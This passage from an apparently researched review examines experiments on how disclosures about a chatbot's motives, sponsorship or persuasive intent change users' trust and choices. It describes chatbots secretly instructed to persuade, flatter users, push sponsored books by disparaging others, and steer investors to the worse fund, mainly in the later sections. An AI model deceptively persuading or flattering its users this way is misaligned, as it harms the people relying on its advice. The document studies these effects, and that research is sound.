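The same unfairness affects the most striking numbers in the study. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also compared people by the motive they perceived. With GPT-3, those who thought the chatbot cared rated its trustworthiness 5.17 on average, and those who thought it was manipulative rated it 2.38. The effect size (*d*) is about 2, compared with 0.8 for the assigned groups.

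This larger gap is not an effect of the statement, because people were not randomly assigned to the groups being compared. They answered the question about motives after the conversation, when they already knew whether they liked the chatbot. Suppose someone reads that the chatbot has no motives, but has such a good conversation that she decides it must care. She ticks "caring" and gives it a 6 for trustworthiness. Someone else reads that it cares, gets a glib reply to a serious problem, ticks "manipulative" and gives it a 2. Grouping by perceived motive puts the first person with the caring group and the second with the manipulative group. Both ratings widen the gap, although neither was a result of the statement.

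The decimals in the reported figures suggest that 78 people thought the GPT-3 chatbot was caring, but only 54 had read that it was. At least 24 therefore got the idea from somewhere else, perhaps from the conversation itself or from what they already thought of AI. Opinions also varied a lot within each group. Of two people who had read that the chatbot had no motives, one was "absolutely amazed" and the other called it a "worthless attempt at a trend".

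The randomly assigned statements had no detectable effect on trust in ELIZA. But mean trust was 3.13 among users who perceived ELIZA as caring, 1.88 among those who perceived no motives and 1.35 among those who perceived it as manipulative, a statistically significant difference with a *d* of about 1.2 between the extremes. Sorting people by their own judgments can therefore produce a 1.8-point gap even when the statements have no detectable effect on trust, so there is no way to tell how much of the 2.8-point gap for GPT-3 comes from the same sorting.

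Believing in a motive may still affect trust. If the caring statement works at all, it presumably does so partly by changing what people believe, and the effect on someone who is fully convinced may well be larger than 0.8. Comparing groups by the motive they perceived can't measure this effect, because it mixes the effect of belief on trust with the effect of a good conversation on both belief and trust.

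The published abstract reports this result as an association with perceiving a caring motive. Other accounts are less precise. MIT News compares people "who were told the AI agent was caring" with people "who believed it was manipulative", so one group is defined by what people were told and the other by what they believed. Comparing the assigned groups shows that the statement itself changed ratings of trustworthiness and empathy when the chatbot used GPT-3.

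### The feedback loop

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also propose a feedback loop between user and chatbot that reinforces the user's expectation. Someone who expects a caring chatbot writes warmer messages. A language model bases its reply on the conversation, so it replies more warmly, which confirms the expectation. A suspicious user starts the opposite loop. In ASU News' *Friend or foe?* (2023), Ed Finn says that "mistrust breeds deeper mistrust" in such conversations, and Pat Pataranutaporn says that the study demonstrated the loop. The mechanism is plausible, and it would also explain why there was little effect with ELIZA, which rephrases the user's words by fixed rules.

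To test this, the researchers scored the sentiment of every message with two standard programs, VADER and TextBlob, which rate how positive a text is on a scale from −1 to 1. They fitted a straight line to the scores over the course of the conversation, so a positive slope means that messages grew more positive. The table gives the GPT-3 slopes in thousandths of a point per message, with an asterisk where *p* is below 0.05.

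| Perceived motive | Chatbot's messages, VADER | Chatbot's messages, TextBlob | User's messages, VADER | User's messages, TextBlob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | +1.0 | +0.7* | +0.0 | −0.3 |
| No motives | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Manipulative | −1.8* | −1.7* | −2.2* | −1.9* |

The upward half of the loop has almost no support here. Among people who thought the chatbot cared, its messages grew slightly more positive, a trend that was significant by TextBlob (*p* = 0.04) but not quite by VADER (*p* = 0.06). Over an average conversation of 41 messages, the rise was about 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale two points wide. By TextBlob, the chatbot's messages rose almost as much for people who saw no motives, so the rise may have little to do with perceived care. The users' own messages showed no trend by one program and became slightly less positive by the other. Pataranutaporn told Scientific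 American that people who think the AI is caring "become more positive toward it". They may have been more positive from the first message, which these trends wouldn't show, but in a loop both sides would grow warmer during the conversation.

Where people perceived manipulation, both programs scored both sides' messages as growing more negative, by roughly 0.1 over a typical conversation. This evidence for the downward half looks better, but the slopes again group people by perceived motive, which people named after the conversation. A conversation that went badly for any reason, such as a string of useless suggestions, would produce the same slopes if it made both sides' messages more negative and led the user to conclude that the chatbot was manipulative.

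The group is also very small. The *p*-values are consistent with a calculation that treats about 400 chatbot messages as separate observations, although the messages seem to come from only 16 conversations. Messages from the same conversation resemble each other, so they carry much less information than 400 independent ones, and the true *p*-values should be higher. The ELIZA results also call for caution, because the only significant slope, a slight fall in the sentiment of users who perceived no motives, appears with VADER but not with TextBlob.

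A fair test would compare slopes between the assigned groups, because then only the statement could explain a difference. The supplement gives slopes only by perceived motive. In the abstract, the researchers write that their work "indicates" the loop over a short time, and they call for research on long-term effects. This weaker wording is closer to what the data support.

According to MIT News, the researchers worry that companies could use such statements to make a chatbot seem more capable than it is, which might lead people to follow bad advice. Pattie Maes, the senior author, suggests preparing people to expect errors and bias instead. The team also thinks that believing an AI is empathetic could help mental health patients. The experiment doesn't establish either effect, since it did not measure whether anyone took bad advice or felt better.

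### Descriptions as placebos

Pataranutaporn told ASU News that the idea came from the placebo effect in medicine, in which a sugar pill helps because the patient expects it to. Researchers in human–computer interaction were already studying "AI placebos" by telling people that an AI was helping them when there was no AI. These studies are mostly about the AI's supposed ability, whereas the MIT statements were about its motives. Their advantage is that they usually measure what people do as well as what they say.

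In the second experiment of *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022), 75 people attempted 40 word-unscrambling puzzles without help and 40 while an AI supposedly read their stress from a webcam and adjusted the difficulty. No adjustment took place. People expected to solve about 24 puzzles with the AI and 21 without it, and afterwards they still rated their performance with it more highly, but they solved 61% in both conditions. In an earlier experiment with 255 people in separate groups, a simple description, in which the difficulty responded to errors, raised ratings, but the more elaborate webcam description did not raise them significantly.

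Kosch and colleagues point out that people who expected a bigger boost from the AI performed better with it (a correlation of 0.28). But as with the perceived motives, nobody assigned these expectations, and someone who expects to do well in a particular round may have other reasons for it, such as feeling more alert.

Later results are mixed, even for ratings. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and told them that AI was improving its movements in two of three rounds. Expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a 7-point scale, but the students were no faster or more accurate, and their later ratings of workload and usability did not improve. With 28 people, the study could have missed small effects. Still, the expectation seems to have mostly disappeared from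 the questionnaires once people had used the mouse, although many still described the "AI" mouse as smoother or faster in interviews.

A description can easily change what people expect, but experience then limits how much of that expectation lasts. People can judge a familiar computer mouse within seconds. It is much harder to tell whether a chatbot's sympathy is well meant, so the effect of a statement about its motives may last longer than the effect of one about its performance. This is a guess, since nobody has compared the two directly.

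The placebo comparison also makes the MIT result sound slightly more impressive than it is. The interesting finding in medicine is that patients feel better after taking a placebo, whereas ratings of a chatbot's trustworthiness are closer to patients' opinions of the pill.

### When negative statements fail

The placebo studies also provide evidence on negative descriptions. In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) had 64 people in a laboratory identify letters that flashed for a twentieth of a second. Some read that an AI adapting the task had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. Others read that it had worsened performance and increased stress, and that it was unreliable and risky. As in the other placebo studies, there was no AI. Both groups expected to do better with the AI, and both were very slightly faster and more accurate when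 they thought it was on (604 against 611 milliseconds, and 90.1% against 89.4% correct).

In one study, people who read a negative description of the AI rated their performance with it about half a point lower on a 7-point scale, with an interval from roughly 1 point lower to just above zero. Kloft and colleagues, who ran the study, conclude that expectations of AI are robust to negative descriptions. But an effect of half a point would matter, and the study's groups of 31 and 33 people were too small to confirm it or rule it out.

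An online follow-up suggests that warnings fail partly because some people don't take them in. All 90 participants read the negative description, but only half had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. That half expected less from the AI, scoring 4.6 on the 7-point scale, where 4 is neutral, compared with 5.1 for the others. Even the half that was tested remained mildly optimistic overall. One participant put a general belief about AI ahead of the description of this system, explaining that AI models improve performance, "so I have no doubt that this one will do the same".

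Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, found a much stronger response to an unfriendly motive. They had 400 Americans play a trust game with 10 tokens to send or keep. When the other player was an AI described as a partner that "wants what's best for you", people sent 6.32 tokens on average. When the AI was described as an opponent that wanted what was best for itself, they sent 3.47, a difference of roughly *d* = 0.9. With human players the gap was about half as large (6.31 and 4.85 tokens), because people sent more to a selfish human than to a selfish AI.

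These players never talked to the AI, so the description was nearly all they had to go on, and it contained exactly what they needed to know for the decision. In the MIT study, people had a polite and attentive half-hour conversation after the warning, which gave them evidence against it. That may be the main reason so few believed it. But the two experiments also differ in other ways. Samson and Zaleskiewicz changed the word "partner" to "opponent" along with the motive, and they had no neutral group, so we can't tell from their result whether the friendly description raised trust or the unfriendly one lowered it. The stakes were also tiny, at a penny per token.

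### Tests with newer chatbots

Nobody appears to have repeated the MIT experiment with a current language model. A replication would need about 150 people in each group, nearly three times as many as the original, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference of 0.3 between the caring and neutral statements.

*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) comes closest to testing these descriptions, but it was small and did not measure trust. It recruited 46 passers-by at places such as fairs, shops and a museum for a 15-minute chat with "Jackie", a companion on the Replika app. Half read that Jackie offered social connection based on "deep mind and emotion". The rest read that its engineers had designed it to simulate social functions without mind or emotion. This resembles the contrast between caring and no motives, although the descriptions are about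 having a mind, not about wanting anything. The study used two scores for how companionable Jackie seemed. The first description raised the score for feeling in tune with Jackie (*p* = 0.04) but had no detectable effect on the score for feeling inspired or improved by it. The two groups did not differ significantly in whether they thought Jackie had a mind, so it is unclear whether the descriptions worked as intended.

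*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings in a far larger study, in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable, so the warning that it would flatter people was true. Some participants saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Others saw the same warning with a sentence about harm to relationships and wellbeing, only a notice that the chatbot was AI, or no banner.

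The notice that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's moral qualities, with a *d* of 0.18 for the shorter one and 0.16 for the longer one, and trust in its performance by 0.11. These effects are much smaller than that of the MIT warning, which lowered trust by 0.4 relative to the neutral statement. But the interval around that 0.4 runs from about 0 to 0.8, so the two results are compatible, and the later estimate is much more precise. The warnings also differ in strength, since a warning that a chatbot may agree with you too readily is less alarming than a warning that it is out to deceive you.

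Neither warning detectably changed how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings shift perceptions without reducing the chatbot's influence. This goes slightly beyond the data on people's sense of being in the right. The researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter, and for both warnings the interval extends to an improvement of about 0.2, so a small benefit is still possible but a large one is not.

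Ibrahim and colleagues also asked people how much the chatbot made them feel understood, validated and cared for. The warnings made no detectable difference to these ratings, with effects of 0.07 or less. The MIT warning had likewise lowered perceived trustworthiness but barely changed perceived empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a flattering chatbot may influence people by making them feel understood. If so, a warning that doesn't change this feeling will do little to protect them.

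## Telling users that a chatbot is meant to persuade or sell

Telling users what a chatbot is meant to persuade them of or sell can be more useful than a general warning that it may flatter or manipulate them, which leaves them to work out what to do about it. The stated intent can reveal which way the chatbot's advice will lean. For example, a customer who knows that a bank built its chatbot to sell a particular savings account can discount its praise for that account and still believe its explanation of compound interest.

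Two older theories suggest that people resist when they learn that someone means to persuade them or sell to them. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's *persuasion knowledge* model (1994) holds that people learn from experience how advertisers and campaigners work. Once they recognise a message as an attempt to influence them, they read it more critically and discount it. Jack Brehm's theory of *reactance* (1966) holds that people who are pushed towards a choice may feel that their freedom is threatened and resist, sometimes by doing the opposite.

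*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) draws on theories of both persuasion knowledge and reactance. People can use persuasion knowledge to discount a sales pitch calmly, whereas reactance should involve some irritation. Persuasion knowledge also implies that a disclosure will do little if people have already worked out what it tells them, and the paper cites earlier research on sponsored Facebook posts in support of this prediction.

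### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

In late July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They instructed the chatbot to persuade participants with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. They presented the conversation to participants as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Participants rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted two to six rounds.

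The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The control group saw a plain chat window. The AI-label group first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that they were about to talk to a chatbot, which a banner repeated during the conversation. The intent group saw the same card with an added warning that read "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". Their card also named the policy the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and disclosed that it had been told not to reveal its aim. The chatbot had no information about which group a person was in, so it could not adapt its arguments accordingly.

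Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 in the AI-label group and 6.3 in the intent group.

The AI label made no meaningful difference. Adjusted for people's starting opinions, its estimated effect was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.1. That interval is within the preset equivalence limits of 3.7 points in either direction (a *d* of 0.15). The label's effects on warmth towards the chatbot and on perceived manipulation were also within their equivalence limits. People had noticed the label, since 98% of the AI-label group remembered it afterwards. But they would have known without it that they were talking to a chatbot, as 98% of the control group did. In the control group, 30% also remembered a label that they had never seen.

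The intent disclosure reduced the chatbot's influence by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3, *d* = 0.25). Only 79% of the intent group remembered the disclosure. If it affected only the people who took it in, its effect on them was about 8.6 points. The estimates show a reduction for all 60 policies, but this is weaker evidence of a consistent effect than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each policy's estimate towards the average.

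The intent group rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale and 0.6 points more manipulative on a 7-point scale than the AI-label group did. Their average manipulation rating was still only about 3.2, so on average they disagreed that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them, even though they had just read its instructions to change their minds without telling them.

The intent group's responses fit persuasion knowledge better than reactance. This group was more aware that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them (by 0.7 points out of 7) and reported arguing against it more in their heads (by 0.5 points). About 15% of them openly disagreed with it in the chat, twice the share in either of the other groups. Anger hardly changed and stayed below 2 out of 7 on average. But people answered these questions after giving their final opinion of the policy, so the answers can't prove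 that critical reading protected them.

Awareness of persuasion also can't be the whole explanation. The control group averaged about 4.6 out of 7 on the awareness questions, so many of them had noticed the persuasion, yet their opinions still moved by 12.6 points. Perhaps they noticed only towards the end or when the questionnaire raised the subject, whereas the intent group knew before the first message.

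#### The cost to the campaign

On 7-point scales, the intent group rated the campaign's methods 0.34 points less acceptable than the AI-label group did, and its support for stronger penalties for organisations that use them was 0.35 points higher. The AI label alone had neither effect. A campaign that disclosed its intent would lose half its influence and some of its reputation, so few are likely to do it voluntarily. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue for making such disclosures binding and auditable, because otherwise users depend on the honesty of whoever deploys the chatbot.

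This doesn't settle whether openness about a sales goal harms trust in general. The disclosure appeared on the researchers' survey page, so users may not have credited the campaign with being honest. It also revealed the order to conceal the chatbot's aim, which would make any organisation look bad. Users might respond better to a bank that wrote "we built this assistant to sell our accounts" on its own website.

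#### Limits of the experiment

The intent disclosure covered the chatbot's aim, its method and its instructions to hide the aim, so the experiment measured only their combined effect. The researchers also chose policies on which people had been easy to persuade in an earlier experiment, and they tested only one model with one strong set of instructions. Participants had to complete two rounds of conversation, whereas people who get such a warning from a real campaign might close the window. The warning's effect might also fade once people have seen it many times.

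Demand effects are another possible explanation. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is meant to change her opinion may report less change to seem independent, even if its arguments impressed her. But participants also disagreed more during the chats, which suggests that their resistance was at least partly real.

It is also unclear whether people were right to be more sceptical. The researchers took their persuasion prompt from a 2025 experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in which fact-checking software rated 62% of GPT-4o's claims as accurate under this prompt, compared with 78% under other prompts. Some distrust was probably justified, but the disclosure did not help people tell true claims from false ones, so they may have discounted both.

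### What European law requires

The AI label in this experiment follows the logic of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 50(1) requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, explain that users must generally learn this by the first interaction, unless it is already obvious. They add that the rule does not require anyone to reveal whose interests the system serves or what its recommendations are meant to achieve.

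The law therefore requires telling users that a persuasive chatbot is an AI, which had no meaningful effect in the experiment, but not that it is meant to persuade, which halved its influence. The exception for obvious cases may even cover chatbots like the one tested, since nearly everyone recognised it as an AI without a label. The rule could still help where people would otherwise mistake an AI for a human, but the experiment didn't test this. The participants were also British, so the experiment tests the reasoning behind the rule, not its effects in the EU.

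Other European laws come closer to regulating intent. The Act's ban on manipulative or deceptive AI applies only under strict conditions, including significant harm. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see a better model in the EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising, which doesn't cover chatbots but requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsors. Firms that give investment advice have to act in the client's best interests, whether or not they automate the advice.

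### Sponsored books

Companies have strong commercial reasons to build persuasive chatbots, since language models are expensive to run. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) notes that major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in their AI products. To test how well this could work, the researchers had 2,012 American ebook readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose.

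Each participant saw a set of books, a fifth of which the researchers had randomly chosen as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and people choosing without influence would pick one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a shopping assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The results were similar for all five models.

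| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 11.7% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 10.7% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 14.6% |

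The chatbot's instructions mattered far more than the switch from searching to chatting. A chatbot that only listed sponsored books first did little better than the search page, but its success more than doubled when it was told to persuade users.

The warning and labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels like those in online shops may not protect people enough. That seems fair, but the experiment doesn't show that labels have no effect, because the confidence interval, after correction for multiple comparisons, runs from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase. The group without labels also took part in January 2026, and the group with labels in February. The chatbot's instructions differed too, because in the labelled version it had to disclose a book's sponsorship whenever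 it mentioned the book. It occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Only 40% of people in the labelled group reported any bias, although the researchers had told all of them that the chatbot would promote some books. Some may have missed or forgotten the warning. Others may have seen the labels but not thought of open promotion as "bias", the word used in the question. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed which books were sponsored but did not apply that knowledge to the chatbot's arguments.

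The way the chatbots argued makes this plausible. They praised the sponsored books, but they also added caveats to the other books or described them perfunctorily. Conversations with more of this disparagement were more likely to end with a sponsored choice, although this is only a correlation. A "Sponsored" label warns readers about the book it is attached to but not about lukewarm descriptions of other books, so a reader who discounted the praise could still choose the sponsored book.

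#### After the researchers revealed the purpose

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups, so people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot valued their choice about as much as the other participants did. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again.

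The share who kept their book fell by 1.2 points in the search group, 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and about 5 points in each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot. Salvi and colleagues interpret the falls as reactance to manipulation. In the group with labels, 23 of the 155 people who had first kept their book now took the dollar, while 3 people switched the other way. This group had already been warned and seen the labels, yet its share fell about as much as in the persuasive groups without labels. People apparently learned something from the final explanation that they had not learned from the labels. Still, most people who had first kept their book did not change their decision.

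### Adverts inside ordinary answers

People in the book experiment knew they were shopping, but an advert may be harder to recognise in a meal plan or a cover letter. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that guessed users' interests from their messages and worked relevant products into its answers. They told 179 people that the study was about the chatbot's personality and had them use it for about half an hour. One group saw no adverts, one saw unlabelled adverts, and one saw adverts with a small "Sponsored" link below the answer. The chatbot used GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, both much weaker than current models.

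Most people in the groups with adverts noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions". About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and hardly anyone clicked it. More people asked the chatbot about the adverts or told it to stop showing them, which suggests that a disclosure within the conversation might work better than a link beside it.

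People rated answers with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than answers without adverts. When the adverts were labelled, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Each group had only about 60 people, or about 30 per model, so the size of these differences is uncertain. But the pattern gives companies an awkward incentive to leave adverts unlabelled, because trust fell only when the adverts were labelled. Like the MIT experiment on stated motives, this one relied mainly on what people reported, so it doesn't show whether the label would have stopped anyone from buying the products.

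### A bank's interest in the choice of fund

Greubel and colleagues designed a financial decision with a right answer, which makes a bad choice easier to identify than when people choose a book. Participants first decided how much of a periodic income of 100 units to invest in an index fund over six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds followed the same index but charged different fees. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while Provider B took 6 units and 3%.

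The better provider depends only on the amount invested. If *x* is the payment per period, *b* the fee on each payment and *a* the share taken at the end, the final value is

(*x* − *b*) × (1 − *a*) × growth of the index

The growth is the same for both providers, so only the first two factors matter. For someone who invests 45 units, their product is 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 with provider A and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 with provider B, so A is better. For someone who invests 100 units, B is better, with 91.2 against 89.2 for A. The two providers are equal at about 66.7 units. For any other amount, one provider leaves the investor with more money whatever the index does, and economists say that it *dominates* the other.

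Of the 300 people who decided without advice, 64% chose the better provider. Another 1,200 got advice from a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini that had secret instructions to steer them towards one of the two providers, chosen at random. When the researchers simply asked the model which provider was better, it was right 99% of the time.

The researchers described the chatbot neutrally to half of these 1,200 people. They told the other half that it came from the investor's bank and that another participant, who played the bank, would get a bonus depending on the investor's choice. They did not say how large the bonus was or which choice would earn it.

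| | Chose the better provider when the chatbot promoted it | Chose the better provider when the chatbot promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot with a disclosed interest | 90.0% | 35.2% |

The chatbot's recommendation changed the share of good choices by 53 percentage points with the neutral description and by 55 with the bank's description. Greubel and colleagues had predicted that the disclosure would make people more sceptical, but found no sign of this. The two groups also gave similar ratings of how satisfied they were with the advice and how much it had influenced them.

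The researchers did not run an equivalence test, but their standard errors imply a 95% interval of about −7 to +11 for the 2-point difference between the two descriptions. The disclosure could therefore have reduced the chatbot's influence by about a seventh, but not by half.

Two features of the design make this result a little less clear. The researchers ran the groups one after another, although adjusting for differences between participants barely changed the estimates. The bank description may also have had opposing effects, since a bank has an interest in the sale but may seem competent in financial matters.

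Human advisers with a similar disclosed bonus had less influence than the chatbot, changing the share of good choices by 31 points. This could be because people are warier of a human with something to gain, or equally because the advisers, mostly ordinary participants, argued less well.

Ignoring the bank's chatbot would not have helped people on average. If good and misleading advice are weighted equally, about 63% of its users chose the better provider, almost the same share as without advice. A disclosure that made everyone ignore the chatbot would have protected the users it misled but deprived the others of good advice. To improve decisions, a disclosure has to help people tell good advice from misleading advice, and this one gave them no information for doing so.

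### Why disclosure worked in one experiment and not in the others

The table compares the three 2026 experiments. The last row gives the change as a share of the chatbot's influence without the disclosure, with rough 95% intervals that leave out the uncertainty in that influence. For the books, influence means the increase in sponsored choices compared with the neutral chatbot.

| | Policies (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Books (Salvi and colleagues) | Funds (Greubel and colleagues) |
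|---|---|---|---|
| What people learned | The chatbot's aim, method and instructions | That it would promote some books, and which ones | That the bank had an interest in their choice |
| Did they know in advance what it would favour? | Yes | Only from labels as books appeared | No |
| Outcome | Opinion on a scale | Choice of a book | Choice of a provider |
| What they could fall back on | Their earlier opinion | Their own taste and the catalogue | A comparison of fees |
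| Change in influence | −52% (−71% to −34%) | −17% (−37% to +3%) | +4% (−14% to +21%) |

The intervals for policies and books overlap slightly, so the difference between a disclosure that "worked" and one that "failed" partly reflects which result reached statistical significance. The difference between policies and funds is much clearer.

The most obvious explanation is what people learned from the disclosures. The investors knew that the bank had something to gain but not from which provider, so they could only suspect that it profited from the one the chatbot recommended. Most people probably assume that a bank has an interest in what its customers buy, so the disclosure may have told the investors little new. If so, the theory of persuasion knowledge would predict a weak effect. By contrast, few people in the policy experiment are likely to have guessed that the chatbot had been instructed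 to hide its aim.

But knowing which option a chatbot favours doesn't seem to be enough to stop most people from choosing it. The book labels showed which titles were sponsored, and most people still chose a sponsored one. If the results differed because of what the disclosures said, the effect may have come from explaining how the chatbot would try to persuade people, or from the shock of reading its instructions.

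Whether a study measures opinions or choices could also matter. Someone who discounts a chatbot's case for a policy can return to her original opinion, but someone who discounts a book recommendation still has to pick a book, and the chatbot's suggestion may be the best lead she has. A small shift on an opinion scale is also easier to produce than a different choice. However, the flattery warnings that Ibrahim and colleagues tested had no detectable effect on one kind of opinion, how far people thought they were in the right. That result fits the explanation based on the warnings' content better, because those warnings described a general tendency of the chatbot, not instructions to argue for a particular view.

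People may be able to use a disclosure only if they can judge the options without the chatbot. In the fund experiment, 88% of people who invested 67 units or more chose the better provider without advice, but only 48% did when the bank's chatbot promoted the worse one. So people who would mostly have chosen well alone could still be swayed, even with the disclosure. However, many of them may have chosen correctly by picking the lower percentage fee, a rule of thumb that happens to work for large investments. They would then have had no good reply to a chatbot that pointed to the higher fee on each payment.

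Low stakes may also explain some of the indifference. With average returns, choosing the worse provider cost someone who invested 45 units about 4 pence, and someone who invested 100 units about 6 pence. Sponsored books were as good as the others on average. People lost little by following a biased recommendation in either experiment, so they had little reason to act on a disclosure even if they understood it. They might be more attentive when choosing a pension or a medical treatment.

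These three experiments differ in all these respects, so they cannot separate the explanations. A direct test could repeat the fund experiment, telling one group only about the bank's interest and showing another the chatbot's full instructions, including the provider it has to promote. If reading the instructions reduced the chatbot's influence, the original disclosure was too vague. If it didn't, the researchers could also give some investors a simple fee calculator, to test whether a warning helps only when people can check the advice.

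## Who provides the chatbot and what they say they intend

Few chatbots come with disclosures as explicit as the ones in these experiments. Users usually see the provider's name and logo, perhaps with a sentence about what the product is for, and have to infer the rest. Someone who opens a chatbot on her university's website may conclude that it is private, accurate and acts in her interest, although the logo only identifies the provider.

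Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, describe this kind of inference in their Trustworthiness Assessment Model. They adapted it from psychological theories of how people judge one another. People can't observe extraversion directly, for example, so they infer it from cues such as talkativeness or a colourful wardrobe, and they are sometimes wrong.

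### How a logo becomes evidence

The model starts with a system's *actual properties*, such as how often it is wrong, who can read the conversations and which company runs it. Whether these properties make it trustworthy also depends on the user's needs. A diagnostic program that is right 85% of the time may be good enough for a novice but not for an expert who does better alone.

Users can't observe most of these properties, so they rely on *cues*, such as a logo, a warning, an answer or a colleague's recommendation. A good cue is available to the user and relevant, meaning that it is actually associated with the property. The user then has to *detect* the cue and *use* it correctly. Information about a chatbot's training data may be relevant, but it doesn't help users who miss the link to it or misunderstand what they read. The result is *perceived trustworthiness*, which Schlicker and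 colleagues compare to a checklist on which the user ticks some requirements, crosses out others and leaves the rest blank.

Users can easily notice a logo, but it is better evidence for some of a chatbot's properties than for others. A university decides what happens to the conversations on its chatbot, so its logo is reasonable evidence about privacy. The logo is poor evidence about accuracy if the university rents the same language model as everyone else. Schlicker and colleagues mention people who take a popular company's logo as a sign of high accuracy. Adding the logo makes a chatbot seem more trustworthy to these people, even though its answers stay the same.

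The model also covers *secondary cues*, which come from other people's assessments of the system, such as a certifier's label or an employer's approval. They save users effort, since hardly anyone can test a language model properly, but they reflect the assessor's standards. An employer may approve a chatbot because it cuts costs, and employees may take the approval to mean that its answers are reliable. Secondary cues can also be deliberately false, like the data in Volkswagen's emissions scandal. The model is purely conceptual, so it can't predict how much weight users will give to a logo.

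### A university's chatbot and ChatGPT

Hannig and colleagues used this model to study opinions of two chatbots at a German university. The university had introduced its own chatbot in late 2024, with its logo and colours on a custom interface. By default it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also powered ChatGPT at the time, and the university had not trained GPT-4o further. Hannig and colleagues surveyed 526 students and employees online in spring 2025. Of these, 116 used both chatbots at least once a month and answered the same questions about each.

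| Average rating (1–5) | University's chatbot | ChatGPT | Published *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 | 0.73 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 | −1.15 |
| Perceived hallucinations | 3.23 | 3.85 | −0.72 |
| Caution about hallucinations | 4.18 | 4.13 | 0.12 |
| Usefulness | 4.01 | 3.98 | 0.04 |

People trusted the university's chatbot about half a point more than the other one, worried much less about privacy and had noticed fewer hallucinations (plausible-sounding statements that are false or invented). These three differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The published effect sizes divide each difference by its standard deviation across people. Dividing by the pooled standard deviation instead would give about 0.7 for trust, 1.4 for privacy and 0.7 for hallucinations. People found the two chatbots equally useful and said they were about equally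 careful with both, although answers to the three questions about caution were not very consistent with each other.

The difference in privacy concerns is at least partly justified, because the university kept chats out of model training, had them processed within the EU and allowed access only through its own network. But users may not have known this. In a five-question test about the university's chatbot, 22% of the people who used both chatbots got everything right and 15% got nothing right.

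The difference in perceived hallucinations is harder to explain. Hannig and colleagues suggest that the university's branding and the lack of a warning in the chat window may have made users less alert. They also gave both chatbots 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to elicit common misconceptions. The university's chatbot answered 25 falsely and ChatGPT 19, but 50 questions are too few to show that the university's chatbot was worse. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 7 percentage points fewer false answers by the university's chatbot to 31 more. In a second test, the university's chatbot recognised hallucinations correctly in 72% of 10,000 examples and ChatGPT in 70%. Recognising hallucinations is a different skill from avoiding them, so this result doesn't explain users' impressions either.

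Users may have reported their experience accurately. More of them used ChatGPT to look up information (67%, compared with 53% for the university's chatbot), and a chatbot has more opportunities to invent facts when looking things up than when polishing a paragraph.

#### Did trust in the university carry over?

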